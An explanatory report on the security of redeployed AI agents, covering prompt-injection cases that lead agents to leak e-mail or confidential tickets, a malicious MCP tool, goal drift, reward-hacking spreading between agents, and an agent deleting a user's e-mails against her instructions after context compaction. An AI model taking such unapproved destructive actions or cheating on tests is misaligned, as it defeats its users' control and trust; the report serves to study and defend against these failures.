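A case in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of ability. An agent had one skill for reading e-mail and another for sending it. An attacker who knew which skills were installed sent a message that led the agent to send private mail out. When the sending skill was removed, the same message no longer worked. This is a single demonstration on one model, but the sending skill was the only thing that changed.

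Tools that could form such chains are common. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for finding and calling tools on separate programs called servers. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 servers and found that 370 (27.2%) offered at least one tool that could serve as a step in a data theft.

Reviewing each new tool by itself is therefore not enough, but reviewing every combination soon becomes impractical. Adding one tool to an agent that has 12 creates 12 new pairs and 66 new groups of three. It takes less work to label each tool with the properties in Meta's table, combine the labels, and check whether all three properties are present. A bill of materials that lists the agent's tools would be a good starting point. The check depends on accurate labels, and the false alarms on ClawHub came largely from labels that a program had assigned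 by matching words.

### Tools that change after approval

Invariant Labs, a security company, warned in 2025 that an MCP server can change a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. Such a change can have the same effect as editing the agent's prompt. According to *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for signed tool definitions, users may not notice because the agent's software typically doesn't recheck the full definition at each use. If the tool keeps its name and version number, users get no new approval request.

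In the code editor Cursor, once a user had approved a tool's configuration in a shared project, anyone who could edit the project could replace the command in it, and Cursor would run the new command without asking again. Check Point Research reported the problem to Cursor in July 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government agency's vulnerability database, lists versions up to 1.2.4 as affected.

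In another case, this one a real theft, somebody published an e-mail tool under the name of the mail company Postmark without the company's involvement. According to Postmark, the impostor built trust over 15 versions and then added code that secretly copied users' e-mails to an outside server. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a public record of the malicious package, dates from 26 September 2025 and identifies version 1.0.16 as the first harmful one. A team that had pinned an earlier version would have been safe until it updated.

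Pinning a tool's version doesn't always keep its behavior the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same test inputs to 59 real tools over eleven weeks, with each tool's version pinned. Seven began to respond differently. A likely reason is that a pinned program can still depend on an outside service that changes. A fingerprint of the tool's definition would not reveal the change in behavior, because the definition stays the same.

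Chen and colleagues propose recording a tool's responses when the team approves it, then later repeating a random selection of the inputs and comparing the responses. In a test on 16 agent tasks, a swapped tool passed corrupted data to 15 tasks without this check and to nine with it. The agent completed as many tasks with the check as without it, so completion rates would not have revealed the corruption. Chen and colleagues note that their method can't detect a tool that leaks data while its responses stay the same. The false Postmark tool may well have been one, since secretly copying an e-mail need not change the confirmation that the agent receives.

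In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) recommends rechecking an entry in the official MCP registry whenever its fingerprint changes, and occasionally rechecking the whole catalogue. The study followed 19,099 servers in the registry for 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of the entries had changed, but only 3.3% had a new description. These descriptions are the registry's short blurbs, not the tool descriptions that a model reads, so the rates for live tools may differ. Rechecking the 5% of entries that had changed most often in the past caught only about 20% of the later description changes among servers already in the registry.

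### Shared agents that use their maker's login

Copying an agent out of Copilot Studio usually drops its access. But if the original is shared and its builder connected its tools with a personal login, every user of the agent works with the builder's permissions.

An agent's tools normally default to the user's own login, but some default to the maker's, and makers keep that setting because it is convenient during testing. Microsoft (2026) lists this among ten common configuration mistakes it has seen in practice. Suppose a refund agent uses the login of its maker, who can open every order in the company, while gift-shop staff can open only gift-shop orders. If the payments team shares the agent with the gift-shop staff, they can read every order through it, because their limit applies to their own accounts, which the agent doesn't use.

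The arrangement also hides who did what. Oswal and Cadeddu observe that when an agent acts with a person's credentials, the logs of the systems it uses show the same entry as if the person had acted. If that person leaves the company, the agent may keep running with nobody responsible for it. Microsoft also found such ownerless agents, along with tool connections that makers had copied between agents and that nobody maintained.

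Administrators can forbid agents from using their makers' logins. According to Microsoft's documentation, all agents in the affected environment then switch at once to asking each user to sign in, and agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail because no user is present. Microsoft's *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026), a July entry in its product plans, describes a narrower control, then still in development, that would stop makers from sharing agents that depend on such logins.

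### Defaults that connect agents to each other

An agent can also gain abilities when somebody publishes another agent on the same platform. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets, and its agents can pass work to one another. AppOmni, a security company, found that by default the platform grouped agents published to the same channel into one team and made each new agent available to the others (The Hacker News, November 2025).

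AppOmni's researcher set up two agents, one that only sorts and summarises tickets and one that can read and change records. A user with few permissions then wrote a ticket containing instructions. When an administrator asked the first agent to process the ticket, it called on the second, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into one the user could read. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

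ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended, and clarified its documentation. AppOmni has an interest in the problem because it sells a product that monitors for such behaviour, but its main recommendations require no purchase. It advises putting agents with different duties in separate teams and having a person approve each use of a powerful tool. The case matters for redeployment because publishing the second agent changed what the summarising agent could bring about, even if its owner had reviewed it carefully and changed nothing afterwards.

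### Derived authority may only narrow

In the cases so far, an agent ends up with authority that nobody chose to give it. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes a rule against this for agents built from other agents. If P<sub>A</sub> and P<sub>B</sub> are the permissions of two parent agents, and P<sub>owner</sub> is what the new owner approves, the child starts with

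P<sub>child</sub> ⊆ P<sub>A</sub> ∩ P<sub>B</sub> ∩ P<sub>owner</sub>.

The child can start only with permissions that both parents hold and the new owner also grants. Suppose the gift-shop team builds an agent from the refund agent and a newsletter agent:

| Permission | Refund agent | Newsletter agent | New owner approves | Child starts with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read order histories | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
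| Read customers' messages | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Pay refunds | Yes | No | No | No |
| Send e-mail | No | Yes | Yes | No |

If the child instead received every permission that either parent had, it could read strangers' messages, see private orders and send e-mail. It would then have all three of Willison's abilities, although neither parent did. Giving the child only the permissions both parents share can't create a new dangerous combination, because the refund agent and the newsletter agent each already have every permission the child holds.

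In Yang's design, a child agent may inherit tested skills, prompts and tool definitions, but it gets a new identity and a new list of permissions. By default, it does not inherit logins, private conversations or signing keys, which would prevent the problem of makers' credentials. Nobody has yet built or tested this design.

Narrowing is a much older idea. In capability-based security, which dates from the 1960s, a program holds tokens that each allow certain operations on a certain object. It can pass on a token with the same rights or fewer, but it can't create rights it doesn't have. Yang's rule is stricter. Under capability-based security, a program that legitimately receives a token for reading messages from one source and a token for sending e-mail from another may use both, even though the combination is new.

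Limiting a child agent to the permissions both parents share works only if those permissions are specific enough. If one parent may refund up to $200 and the other up to $50, the child should be able to refund up to $50. But if the permission list records only that both parents have "the refund tool", the child gets the tool without either cap.

Removing a permission can also disable a safeguard. Suppose two parent agents can both pay refunds, but only one can read the log of account changes. A child given only the permissions they share could still pay refunds but couldn't check for stolen accounts, because that check needs the log. To prevent this, whoever builds the child would have to grant both permissions or neither.

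### When the new job needs new permissions

One objection to this rule is that teams redeploy agents to do something new, which often requires new access. The child in the table can only read orders, which makes it nearly useless to the gift shop. Teams combine two agents because the agents differ, so the intersection will often leave out what made the combination attractive. If the rule were applied without exceptions over several generations, it could only make agents less capable.

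The rule limits what a child inherits, but its owner may give it more authority later. In Yang's design, a reduction in authority can take effect immediately, but an increase has to go through the owner rather than the model. The gift-shop team can still have an agent that sends e-mail, as long as somebody grants that permission and the record shows who granted it, for what purpose and for how long.

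These records also make reviews shorter. If each generation starts with no more permissions than the last one had, a later agent can have only the original permissions and those that somebody has granted since. A reviewer then needs to read only the grants, however many times teams have copied the agent. The subscriptions team's batch-refund tool would have been one such grant, and its approval would have been a good time to ask whether the $200 rule covered it. The person approving a grant should look at everything the agent will then be able to do, because the risk of a permission such as sending e-mail depends on what else the agent can do.

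Requiring new permission grants is a burden. For example, some background agents stop working without their makers' logins. If people have to approve too many requests, they may stop reading them, like the Uber contractor who finally accepted an attacker's login prompt. Requiring a new decision only when an agent's authority grows seems better than asking about every action, though nobody has yet measured how teams would behave under such a rule.

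### Misuse of a permission that was properly granted

Narrowing determines which permissions an agent has, but not what it does with them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. Oswal and Cadeddu give the example of a network rule that lets an agent reach the payment system but doesn't determine which payments it may make.

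The ServiceNow case had this form. The agents ran with the rights of the administrator who had started the task, which included reading the confidential ticket. The attacker didn't have those rights but got the agents to use them. Security researchers call a program in this position a "confused deputy", after a 1988 paper by the programmer Norm Hardy. Hardy described a compiler that was allowed to write to a system's billing file. A user without that permission named the file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

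More specific permissions prevent some misuse. The payment service can enforce the rule that refunds go only to the original card because it has the card details for each refund. It could enforce a maximum amount in the same way.

A limit on what an agent may use its access for is harder to enforce this way. The gift-shop agent needs to read customers' messages to settle refunds, so its permission to read them passes every test in Yang's formula. When a colleague asks it to pick out unhappy customers for a discount, it reads the same messages with the same permission. The system that stores the messages can't distinguish the two uses unless something outside the agent records which task each request belongs to.

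## Does an agent keep its old purpose when its memory and history come with it?

Along with its files and permissions, a redeployed agent may keep the conversation so far, notes in memory or a job that another agent left unfinished. The model receives this history together with its new instructions, which are often much shorter.

Suppose the retailer recalls a faulty kettle, and the payments team tells the refund agent to approve every kettle claim without looking for signs of account takeover. When the recall ends, the team restores the original prompt but lets the agent continue in the same conversation, which contains 300 examples of it approving claims without that check. In situations like this, some models follow the prompt and others follow the examples. Shortening the history can cause the opposite failure, because a summary may leave out the limits.

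### Continuing a weaker agent's work

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a simulation to measure goal drift within a single run. The agent manages a portfolio at a fictional hedge fund. Its system prompt tells it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it holds, and each stock serves only one of these goals. The agent receives e-mails and news articles that push it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch.

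All four models tested drifted to some degree, although the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. Drift was worse when an agent had to pursue the other goal first and then switch back. When the researchers replaced that first phase with filler text of the same length, most drift scores fell substantially. When they replaced only the agent's own replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replies. Drift therefore seems to come more from agents copying the pattern of their earlier replies than from distance from the original instruction. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

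Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the simulation to test what happens when one model takes over another's run. They tested eight model configurations, with ten runs per experiment, and measured drift at each step t as

GD<sub>t</sub> = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T,

where S is the money in stocks that serve the goal, M is the money in stocks that serve the opposite goal, and T is the total budget. A score of 0 means no drift and 1 means complete drift. For example, if an agent with a $10 million budget should maximise profit but has $4 million in high-growth stocks and $6 million in low-emission ones, its score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (4 − 6) / 10, or 0.6.

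Every model except GPT-4o-mini drifted little or not at all when working alone under pressure for 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then gave the models the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further in the same direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which work through a problem in writing before they act, usually recognised the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. Every model continued the same GPT-4o-mini run, so another history might have produced a different ranking.

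In a harder version, the inherited history included a planned switch from cutting emissions to making profit. When the emissions phase had lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. The other models put new money into profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited, as in the worked example. A redeployed agent could easily do something similar. The refund agent might start checking new kettle claims again but still pay the unchecked ones it had already queued.

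Some of this drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini kept to its goal consistently only after Menon and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying that the budget included money already invested.

### A new system prompt on an old history

The goal-reversal test is closest to an ordinary redeployment, because the same model continues with its own history and a new purpose. Each model spent 15 steps maximising profit. Menon and colleagues then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions, without sending a message about the change, and ran ten more steps. They counted a run as a successful switch if its average drift from the old profit goal over those ten steps was above 0.8.

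They also tested whether models rank the system prompt above the user, as developers intend. The system prompt asked for profit, and a user message straight after it asked for lower emissions, with no long history or outside pressure.

| Model | Continuing GPT-4o-mini's run | New system prompt after 15 steps | User contradicts system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Return to the right goal | Adopt the new goal | Follow the system prompt in every run |
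| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | Drifts further | Adopts the new goal | Mostly follows the user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Recognises the goal but pursues it poorly | Adopts the new goal | Mostly follows the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | Some drift | Keeps the old goal | Mostly follows the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Recognises the goal but pursues it poorly | Usually adopts the new goal | Follows the system prompt more often than the standard version |
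| Qwen3-235B, standard | Drifts further | Keeps the old goal | Follows the system prompt more often than all but the two GPT-5 models |

In one run, the standard Claude model kept investing in BP and EOG, the fastest-growing stocks available. In another run, the reasoning version wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate" and decided to sell its high-emission stocks.

Reasoning seems to have helped Claude, but there is little evidence that it helps in general. Only Claude and Gemini were tested both with and without reasoning, and Gemini switched goals in both cases. Ten runs is also a small sample, since a model that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding in all ten. The e-mails and news always opposed the current goal, so after the switch they encouraged the pursuit of profit. The old history was therefore not the only influence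 working against the new prompt.

Scores on the instruction-ranking test didn't reliably predict resistance to drift. Qwen3-235B usually ranked the system prompt first, yet it drifted after a takeover and didn't follow the new prompt. The standard Claude model didn't follow a new goal in its system prompt but did follow one in a user message. With such a model, it might work better to state the new purpose in the conversation as well as in the system prompt, although Menon and colleagues didn't test this with a long history.

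They repeated most of the experiments in a simulated emergency room, with five runs each. The agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while deaths and complaints put pressure on it to put the sickest first. They measured drift as the share of possible ordering mistakes the agent made in the queue. Models recovered much better here, and only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after taking over a run that had drifted under pressure. The task may be easier, since sorting a queue involves fewer choices than managing a portfolio. The test also shows that a low drift score measures obedience, not good conduct, because an agent that drifts here is treating the sickest patients first.

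Menon and colleagues ran their tests between December 2025 and February 2026, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the takeover or reversal tests on models released since. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), where agents spend hours building browser games, GPT-6.1 Sol was still working entirely towards its assigned goal in the last quarter of large tasks. It followed its initial plan less closely by then, mostly because of work approved later. But those agents never had to give up a goal, as a redeployed agent does. Newer models also still differ in how much a long session affects them. *ContextEcho* (2026), which measures changes in a coding agent's persona, found strong drift in Claude Opus 5 and almost none in GPT-6.

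### Habits learned from other agents

An agent may also inherit a record of what its teammates did. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems, each with one wrong test that correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to write code to fit particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete properly. In the team experiments, agents could open a file of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected.

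When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In the live teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then tested whether the habit carried over to a new problem with an empty team record. Among agents that continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore disappeared when the conversation was not carried over.

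Labelling bad conduct as bad was less effective. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Vaid didn't test whether deleting the rejected cheats would work better.

Most of these experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the effect varied with both the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on another.

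### When a summary leaves out the limits

If a full history preserves old habits, a summary might seem safer. Agents often have to work from summaries anyway, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. When a conversation approaches that limit, the agent's software typically has a model summarise it, discards the original and continues from the summary, a process called compaction.

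In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, asked an agent running on the personal-assistant software OpenClaw to suggest which e-mails to archive or delete, and told it not to act without her approval. The same request had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction", she wrote in a post that Willison reproduced. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent tried to delete her e-mails despite repeated commands to stop.

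Compaction is Yue's own explanation, but it may be incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the situation with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. The agent made no unapproved deletions in 100 sessions before compaction, but made them in 30 of those sessions afterwards. The summary kept the constraint in only 25 sessions. According to the published counts, the agent made unapproved deletions in two of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the 75 where the constraint was lost. When the user repeated the constraint after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13.

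A summary of an agent's history is dangerous when it omits the agent's limits. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) found no loss of control with the full history or with a summary that kept the limits, but a rate of 87% with a summary that left them out. The tests covered areas where such failures were common, so 87% is not a typical rate.

Estimates of how often summaries lose limits vary widely. The average of 17% mentioned earlier comes from Wang and colleagues, who mostly used smaller open models and inserted constraints into long conversations, many of them pieced together from separate ones on similar topics. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% of users' constraints survived the next summary. That is probably closer to normal coding work, but the average hides a large difference:

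| Type of instruction | Share lost |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. An agent can often tell from its files what it is building, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

Losses also add up over repeated summaries. In another experiment, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth, even though the software included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. These omissions can't explain why the agents began to cheat, because they did so before the first summary.

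Storing limits separately is more reliable. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any limits into a list, which the software attached to the summary. This kept more than 90% of the limits. Teams can also put lasting limits in the system prompt. The software that Salle and colleagues used supplies this prompt again after every compaction.

Someone still has to keep such a list up to date. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes agents that act on an old version of a fact or constraint even when they also have the newer one. If a supervisor lowers the refund limit from $200 to $100, replacing the old entry would be safer than adding a second one.

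### Handing on part of a job

When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent may see only a short description of the task. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how limits change in these handoffs. A reviewer identified a reason to stop, such as a missing approval, and another model call wrote the handoff. An executor then chose an action without seeing the original policy. In one example, the handoff described a missing security approval as a formality that could wait, and the executor tried to send the document.

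When handoffs left approval for someone to settle later, 76.7% no longer ruled out the forbidden action, and the executor chose that action in 60.8% of cases. Compressing the information in several steps weakened 97.2% of handoffs but led to forbidden actions in only 31.9% of cases, because executors often chose a safe action anyway. When the handoff passed on the reviewer's finding directly, executors never chose the forbidden action.

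These rates may be higher than in practice, since the tasks were synthetic and the executor was told to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for caveats alone. Sun and colleagues also tested a simple repair on 64 handoffs, most of them damaged. They added a clear instruction to stop, the missing condition, the person who could resolve it and a safe alternative, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. For the refund agent, such a handoff might read: "Do not pay this $900 refund. It needs a supervisor's approval. Until then, tell the customer that it is under review."

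Omitting the explicit stop raised the rate of forbidden actions from zero to 7%, while omitting any one of the other three parts left it at zero. Telling the executor to check for authorisation reduced forbidden actions to 1.6% but did not fix the handoff text, so another agent that received it could still make the mistake.

Delegation can also add false information. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), GPT-5 had to answer a question about the 2026 novel *The Calamity Club* but sent its helper a request for the release year of a film with that title. The helper's guess was 1913, which GPT-5 gave as its final answer.

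### What a clean start costs

A team can avoid inherited habits by starting a new conversation, but the agent then also loses useful knowledge. Some tools, such as Claude Code, let the team either start anew or keep the history. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an ordinary subagent starts without the earlier conversation, while a "fork" (here a type of subagent, not a copied agent) inherits all of it.

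An inherited history can improve or worsen an agent's conduct. When Arike and colleagues had GPT-4o mini continue runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it drifted less than when it continued its own, although most of the differences were not statistically significant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never invested against its goal in 240 of its own runs, but it sometimes did so when continuing runs by GPT-4o mini.

Salle and colleagues measured how much performance agents lose when software discards more of their history. On a test that involved reproducing research papers, GPT-5.4 scored 0.59 with ordinary summaries and 0.43 when the software deleted its earlier reasoning before summarising. Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well either way. The comparison covered only three papers, with two runs each. On the program-rebuilding tasks, where most of an agent's progress is in files it can reread, how the history was shortened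 made no significant difference.

A clean start is therefore likely to lose little if the work is in files, but more if important facts exist only in the conversation. A new refund agent might have no record that its predecessor had already sent a payment that the order system doesn't show yet, and could pay the customer twice. Passing on short notes about open cases would prevent that. Vaid's results suggest that notes carry over fewer bad habits than a full conversation, and a supervisor can realistically compare a page of notes with the approved limits before the new agent starts work.

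## What can provenance records prove about where an agent came from?

Before a team can compare a copied agent with its approved limits, it has to find out which version the copy came from and what people have changed since. Software companies already have tools for tracing this in ordinary programs. Applied to an agent, these tools can show who issued a text, that nobody has altered it, or that a rule has been deleted, but they can't show that the agent follows the remaining rules.

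### What each tool was designed to prove

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and with a sound algorithm two different files practically never share one. If a file's hash matches the published hash, it is the same file that the hash was published for.

A digital signature lets anyone with a public key check that the holder of the matching secret key signed exactly this text. Sigstore, a widely used signing service, issues short-lived keys linked to developers' existing accounts, so they don't have to guard a key for years. It records the signatures in a public log.

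A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components, usually in the SPDX or CycloneDX format. When somebody finds a security hole in a component, a company can search its SBOMs for affected programs.

These lists don't describe how the components became the finished program, but SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) build records do. They use in-toto's standard form of signed statement, which identifies a product by its hash and makes a claim about it. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the records cover who or what ran the build, the instructions and settings used, and the hashes of the dependencies. They help reveal when somebody has swapped a file between the source code and the program that a user installs.

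PROV is a standard vocabulary from the web standards body W3C for describing any kind of history. It has entities (things such as files), activities (events that use or produce things) and agents (the people or software responsible). The refund agent would be an entity when somebody edits its prompt and an agent, in PROV's sense, when it pays a customer. PROV doesn't make a history trustworthy, so the record still needs a signature.

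None of these tools was built to judge conduct. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating their output as automatic proof that a system is safe, meets its requirements, or was approved by someone with authority.

### A record for the gift shop's copy

Suppose the payments team had signed a record of version 1.4 of its refund agent, and the gift-shop team had written one for its fork. The record below is invented, and its hashes are shortened.

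| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parent | Refund agent 1.4, payments team (hash of its record: 7be1) |
| System prompt | Hash c41f (parent's prompt: e07a) |
| Fraud skill | Hash 88d2, same as parent |
| Refund tool's description | Hash 3a9c, same as parent |
| Model | Hosted by its provider; name only, hash unknown |
| Changed lines | Four deletions, including "Use a customer's messages and order history only for the refund at hand" |
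| Editor | A named member of the gift-shop team |
| Reason | "Shorten prompt to make it easier to read" |
| Inherited constraints | All four |
| Signature | Gift-shop team's key |

The entry for inherited constraints is wrong. The gift-shop team copied the list from the payments team's record and never compared it with the shortened prompt.

The marketplace team now wants to copy this agent. It can check the record in five steps:

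1. **Check the signature**, using a public key from the company directory and not from the record itself. If it is valid, somebody with the gift shop's key issued the record and nobody has altered it since.
2. **Hash the files it received** and compare the results with the record. A match means that these are the files the record describes.
3. **Fetch the payments team's record**, check its signature and compare its hash with 7be1. This confirms what the parent version contained.
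4. **Delete the four listed lines from the parent's prompt** and hash the result. If the hash is c41f, the deletions account for every difference between the two prompts.
5. **Look for each of the four constraints.** The data rule is missing, so the list of inherited constraints is false.

Rebuilding the prompt from its parent would reveal a fifth change even if the gift shop hid it, because the hashes would not match. A person has to read the prompt to check for the constraints, since an editor may have reworded a rule without weakening it. The signature remains valid even after the marketplace team finds the false entry.

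The card rule is code in the payment service, so none of the copied files contains it. The record can name the service, but to check the rule, the marketplace team would have to ask the payments team or try a test refund to another card.

The editor and reason given in the record are only claims by whoever signed it. If the whole team shares one key, the signature doesn't even identify the person. The record also doesn't show that somebody with authority approved removing the data rule, and that approval determines whether the removal was drift. A signed approval that quoted the deleted line would be much better evidence, although a manager can sign something without reading it. *After the Party* (2026), a study of the skill registry ClawHub, similarly points out that filled-in fields for owner, version and review status don't show that anyone inspected the skill.

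Records are most useful when they form a chain. If the marketplace team includes the hash of the gift shop's record in its own, and the subscriptions team does the same with the marketplace's record, a reviewer can trace the subscriptions agent back to the version that the director approved. The reviewer would see the missing data rule as well as the new batch-refund tool.

The chain wouldn't reveal that the fraud skill is outdated, because the skill's hash would still match the parent's. The record would correctly show that the skill was copied unchanged, but somebody would still have to ask the payments team whether a newer version exists.

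### What a valid record leaves open

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, point out that a valid signature doesn't show that a record includes every relevant fact, or that its claims are true. The signature also can't stop anyone from deleting the record. (Both work for JFrog, which sells tools for storing and distributing software.)

Even a complete and accurate record doesn't prove how the agent will behave. The Kicker tests showed that the same prompt, with the same hash, can lead to far more violations on one model than on another.

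The origin of a hosted model is harder to prove, because the customer never receives a file to hash. The record can only give the model's name, and the provider may change the model behind that name. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes that providers issue a certificate linking each model name to a specific version of their service, much as a website's certificate links its address to a key. Customers could check the certificate, but they would still have to trust the provider not to change the model behind it.

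Downloading a signed model doesn't fully solve the problem either, because people who run models on their own machines typically use a compressed version, often made by someone other than the model's developer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a common format for compressed models. Of the 198 that contained model files, none recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the compression and get an identical file.

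The zero partly reflects the file format, which has no field for the software environment that did the compression, so no file could have passed that part of the test. An outsider could obtain the original inputs for 148 of the 198 files. Liu and Tsai also tried to recreate files from four repositories. They could not reproduce any of the standard 4-bit files from the published information alone, but once they supplied two missing settings, seven of eight target files matched exactly on common x86 processors. Publishers could therefore record the missing information. Without it, a signature on the compressed file shows who issued the file but not whether it faithfully represents the developer's model.

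Written instructions raise a more basic difficulty, because nobody has settled what counts as a component. Unlike a program with a list of its packages, a skill can mention another skill, a package or an outside service anywhere in its text. The skill format requires only a name and a description. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) notes that a skill's full set of dependencies may not exist until the agent is using it.

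In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a program to find such dependencies and ran it on 1.43 million skills. A name was often not enough to identify a skill, since 58.73% of skills shared a name with another. Many dependencies were also indirect. Of the packages from npm, the main JavaScript registry, 71.87% came in through another skill, so a reviewer who read only the first skill would have missed them.

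Copied passages are even harder to track. The US cybersecurity agency CISA advises developers in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) to list code pasted from another project as if it were a fork. There seems to be no comparable rule for a paragraph pasted from another team's prompt, and the guidance allows a bill of materials to leave out files that aren't code.

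A limit can also depend on a tool, as the $200 rule depends on the single-refund tool. *AgentFlow* (2026) argues that an agent's bill of materials should show which agents can use which tools and which safeguards protect high-impact actions. If the payments team had recorded that the rule depended on the tool, software could have warned the subscriptions team that the rule would no longer apply to anything once the tool was removed.

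All of this assumes that the record travels with the agent, but a plain file copy usually leaves it behind. An exact copy can still be traced to its source if somebody keeps a searchable register of hashes. That might work for many public skills, since about half the files in the GitSkills collection were exact duplicates. But editing even one character changes the hash, so it no longer matches the one in the register. A company can refuse to deploy any agent that lacks a record, as Kainan and Hershman recommend for code written by agents.

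### Standards for AI systems and agents

Governments have started to extend bills of materials from ordinary software to AI. In June 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries published *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed with a list of about 50 "minimum elements" that cover the system as a whole and its models, datasets, infrastructure and security.

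Some of these elements suit forked agents well, because a record can state that one component derives from another, and a model's description can include the models it came from. Under the guidance, a record's author who has no access to the model file should mark the hash as unknown instead of leaving it blank.

The list covers limits on what an agent may do in much less detail. It has no element for an agent's instructions. The closest element to a statement of purpose is "intended application area", and its examples are broad categories such as finance or healthcare. A builder could describe a safeguard under "security controls", but the examples there are mostly technical measures such as encryption and input filters. The group considered a separate element for how autonomously a system acts, but decided against it. A record of the gift shop's agent could therefore contain every element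 and still not mention the data rule.

None of the G7 elements is mandatory. In *Driving AI Transparency*, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that an optional list can't serve as a minimum, and that some entries are too open-ended for companies to complete consistently. They would start with a shorter list, including each model's name, version, supplier, origin, licence and hash, and have whoever fills it in state what they don't know. They acknowledge that even this list can't fully capture how an agent behaves at a particular moment.

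Rules for ordinary software are more developed. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. In July 2026, CISA and 17 partner agencies added hashes and the author's signature to their minimum SBOM elements for all software. This guidance also creates no new requirements, and it leaves AI-specific elements to other documents, including the G7 list.

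Researchers have proposed several record formats for agents. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) extends the CycloneDX format to record each skill's hash, dependencies and declared permissions. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) records the authority that a deployed agent has, and Jia and colleagues propose a "SkillBOM" that treats skills as components in their own right. These formats would include more information relevant to inherited limits than the G7 list does, but a company that adopted one today could not expect its suppliers to use the same one.

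A model's signature protects against a swapped file only if someone checks it, and publishers have made faster progress on signing than users have on checking. The Open Source Security Foundation has a specification for signing models, and NVIDIA uses it for the models in its catalogue. But according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), people still have to set up the check by hand when a server downloads a model.

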